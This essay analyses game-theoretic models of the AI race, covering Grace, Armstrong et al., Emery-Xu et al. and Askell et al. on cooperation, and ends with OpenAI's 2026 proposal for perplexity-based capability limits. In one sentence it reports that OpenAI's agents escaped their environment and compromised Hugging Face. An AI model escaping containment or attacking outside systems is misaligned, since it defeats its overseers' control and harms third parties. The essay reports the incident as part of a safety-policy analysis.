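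Against a rival that builds, however, the threshold stays at 90 percent. The game makes the large assumption that once the rival's project has put everyone in danger, a second project adds no further risk. If each project separately carried a 10 percent risk, two would carry 19 percent, and A would do slightly better by holding back (−19) than by racing (−20), even while B raced. Whether A should race a racing rival therefore depends heavily on how much danger the second project adds.

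### Grace's argument, 2022–2026

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work helps the other side. One of her examples seems to clearly favor racing. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. AI is fairly safe, with a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody solves the safety problem and a further 7 percent chance of a permanently mediocre future. A side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, while one that puts it all into speed has an even chance.

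The best choice in this example is still to put everything into safety. Half of that work carries over to the rival, who then wins with a much safer system. That outcome is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

The result depends on the rival using the research, and one of Grace's friends doubted it would. Grace claimed only that the answer changes with assumptions nobody can yet settle, not that slowing down is always right.

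Grace's essay answered a common worry that a campaign for caution would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, leaving the future to reckless ones. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), published the same day, described a dilemma in which going too fast could cause a catastrophe and going too slowly could let someone less cautious cause it. Grace pointed out that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, then China was in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree.

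In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because another might sprint and would be less careful. She added that researchers and investors may gain fame or money from winning, even if the outcome matters little to everyone else. Racing can therefore be rational for a company even when it isn't worth the risk for its country.

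Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered the objection that AI companies say they are racing and behave accordingly. She argued that this shows what people are doing, but not that it is in their interest. Chess champions, for example, could play fiercely at an event that gave prizes only for checkers. She also imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies could, without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers. A city in that position would have little reason to want the biggest horse just because another city was pulling one in.

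The image separates two questions that talk of a race tends to merge, but it doesn't show whether the horse holds treasure or soldiers. Someone who thinks treasure is much more likely, and who fears what a richer neighbour would do, could accept everything Grace says and still keep pulling the horse.

### What a small lead might buy

Supporters of racing can also reply that a country should go fast now because a lead would let it slow down later for safety work. Some safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study something very similar to it. A developer that is a year ahead could stop at that point and spend several months on tests, but one that is level with its rival could not.

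This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the leader actually stops. A company that is seven months ahead of its Chinese competitors and three weeks ahead of an American one can pause for only three weeks without losing its lead, unless the American companies agree to pause together. The pause also has to be long enough to make the system safe. Grace thinks winning is futile for the more careful team if it has no way to do that.

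A small lead could give the leader time to be careful but also push the rival to take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that can use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind waits, because cutting corners gives it little chance of winning. A bitter rival that is only somewhat behind may gamble on an unsafe version.

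### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which is older than the public argument about an AI arms race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a *capability*, drawn at random from a range starting at zero. Each then chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. At a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

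A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 minus *enmity*. An enmity of 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

#### Two teams

In an example with two teams, enmity is 1, the teams' capabilities are 1.4 and 1.0, and each team knows both capabilities. If both take complete precautions, they score 0.4 and 0. The weaker team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, and it has every reason to, since losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team responds by cutting its own safety, and so on.

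The cuts end when the weaker team has no precautions left and a score of 1.0. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of 0.4, so it wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20 percent. The weaker team would no longer gain by cutting its precautions to get ahead, because it would be fairly content to let a careful rival win.

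This rule partly supports the argument that a lead increases safety. But at full enmity, a lead of 0.1 still leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

#### How knowledge adds danger

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but knows only that its rival's is somewhere between 0 and 2. At an enmity of 1, each team's best choice is a safety level of half its capability. The stronger team, whose capability is 1.4, chooses 0.7 and wins with a 30 percent chance of disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take complete precautions, because cutting them is as likely to turn a win into a disaster as to produce a win.

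The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for this pair, for a less equal pair, and on average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Teams know neither | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.0 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average of all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Two teams become reckless if they learn that they are close, while learning that they are far apart eases the pressure on the leader. At full enmity, this knowledge does more harm than good on average, which Armstrong and colleagues called an information hazard.

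The result does not always hold. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with full knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge. The number of teams also matters. With five teams instead of two, and the table's range and enmity, the risk is at least 60 percent whatever the teams know.

### When knowledge makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by the tiniest margin wins for certain. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a paper they had drafted by 2022, kept most of the earlier model but made the outcome uncertain. If the two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

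*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. When *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state whose score is 0.4 higher than its rival's wins about 60 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 98 percent of the time when *m* is 10. The 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

States are less tempted to cut corners in a less decisive race, because doing so adds danger without adding much chance of winning. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of where states stand is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6, and is safer below that.

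Decisiveness can also change as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given effort would achieve. By 1942, American scientists could forecast the remaining work fairly well. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this made the race more decisive and more dangerous. They warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could have the same effect if governments believe it.

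They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This fits AI better, since a company that comes second still releases its models.

The paper's historical cases are less convincing than its mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built missiles rapidly because it privately believed it was far behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. But American officials learned in 1961 that they were well ahead and kept building. The build-up also mostly involved making more missiles, whereas the model is about taking risks with an unfamiliar technology.

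Sputnik fits better. The Soviet Union revealed its capability by launching the satellite, and the United States learned that it was close behind. The American satellite programme, to which President Eisenhower had given little priority, then became urgent. One American launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded the following month.

Specialists on AGI disagree along similar lines. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument holds only if openness calms governments more than speed makes them careless. In both mathematical models, openness can have the opposite effect when rivals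 are hostile and nearly level.

### What this means for Belfield's advice

Belfield advised people to find out whether they are really in a race, and first whether the rival is racing at all. If it is not, the reason for cutting corners disappears. Neither model gives any reason to avoid learning this, because both assume that every team is racing and cover only what happens when the teams learn how capable the others are. The 2013 model suggests only that teams might be better off not knowing each other's capabilities.

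The models also assume that a team that does not know its rival's capability still knows the true range of possibilities and guesses without bias. American analysts in 1957 had no such range, and the Air Force had an interest in guessing high. In practice, people who do not know a rival's capability often guess out of fear, which can lead to the same recklessness as learning that the rival is close.

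The models do show that the advice carries a risk, because an investigation might reveal that the rival is racing and nearly level. If Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap is right, and seven months is a small lead in a decisive race, American and Chinese officials who both accept that figure may take more risks than they would if they didn't know the gap.

The effect of information also depends on who receives it. In the models, public information reaches both sides, but intelligence from a spy satellite reaches only the government that owns it. A government that discovers it has a comfortable lead could quietly take more care. If it announces the lead, it may reassure its own public and spur on its rival.

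A government should therefore look for evidence about the rival's intentions as well as its progress, and decide in advance how to respond if the news is bad. In both models, reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know, so talks that make a rival's success less frightening are useful.

### Conditions for cooperation

In a stag hunt or a contest that may destroy both sides, two players can both hold back if each trusts the other enough. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked what would make this more likely among AI companies. They defined cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety and related work, which companies can do while still competing on everything else.

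Suppose that a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Let *a* be its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Each of their five conditions changes one of these terms:

- **High trust:** each company expects the other to cooperate (*p* is high).
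- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone does not lose much (*b* is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** a company that cheats does not gain much (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both suffer if neither cooperates (*d* is low).

No level of trust is enough to stop a company from racing in Grace's arms race, because *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining companies that cheat. Expecting to deal with a rival again can also give a company a reason to keep its word.

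Outsiders can change the payoffs, as they have in other industries. Drug companies also profit from being first, but regulation, lawsuits and the loss of customers make carelessness expensive. American nuclear power companies inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider this scheme more successful than a similar one for chemical companies, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

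### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that belief in human control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

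OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested using *perplexity* to measure progress toward such limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would stop a company from going below a certain figure until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

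The proposal is strongest on shared downside. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by early September, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its development. A company that has had such an accident has good reason to think *d* is low. The shared upside is also large if companies believe, as OpenAI says it does, that superintelligence is not worth having without human control.

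Trust has begun to improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he published them anyway. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Askell and colleagues would recognise this as a way for trust to grow, with each company taking a small risk and seeing the other respond. The exchange also makes private information public, which the 2013 model suggests is dangerous for close and hostile rivals. The risk is reasonable if the figures lead to an agreement, but less so if each company only learns from them how fast it has to go.

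The proposal is weaker at keeping any one company's advantage low. Perplexity doesn't measure the gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and reward. A company could keep to the agreed perplexity figure, put more effort into reinforcement learning and still pull ahead. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

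Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best models did. Ivanov doubts we can assume this holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That delay might still be useful, but a company that wanted to get around the cap would have plenty of room to do so without breaking the rules.

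Low exposure is the hardest condition to meet. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the common limits individually. The first company to reach a limit and stop could lose customers and researchers to any that continued, and those that continued would face no penalty unless a government imposed one. A law that applied the same limit to every American company would remove much of this exposure and reduce the gain from cheating.

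An American pause would not bind Chinese companies. They would have some time to catch up, while American companies would be using up their lead, which was supposed to give them time for safety work. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests one kind of bargain, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because either side would lose something by breaking it. However, the United States would have to offer China useful technology, and since 2022 it has mostly tried to keep its best chips from China.
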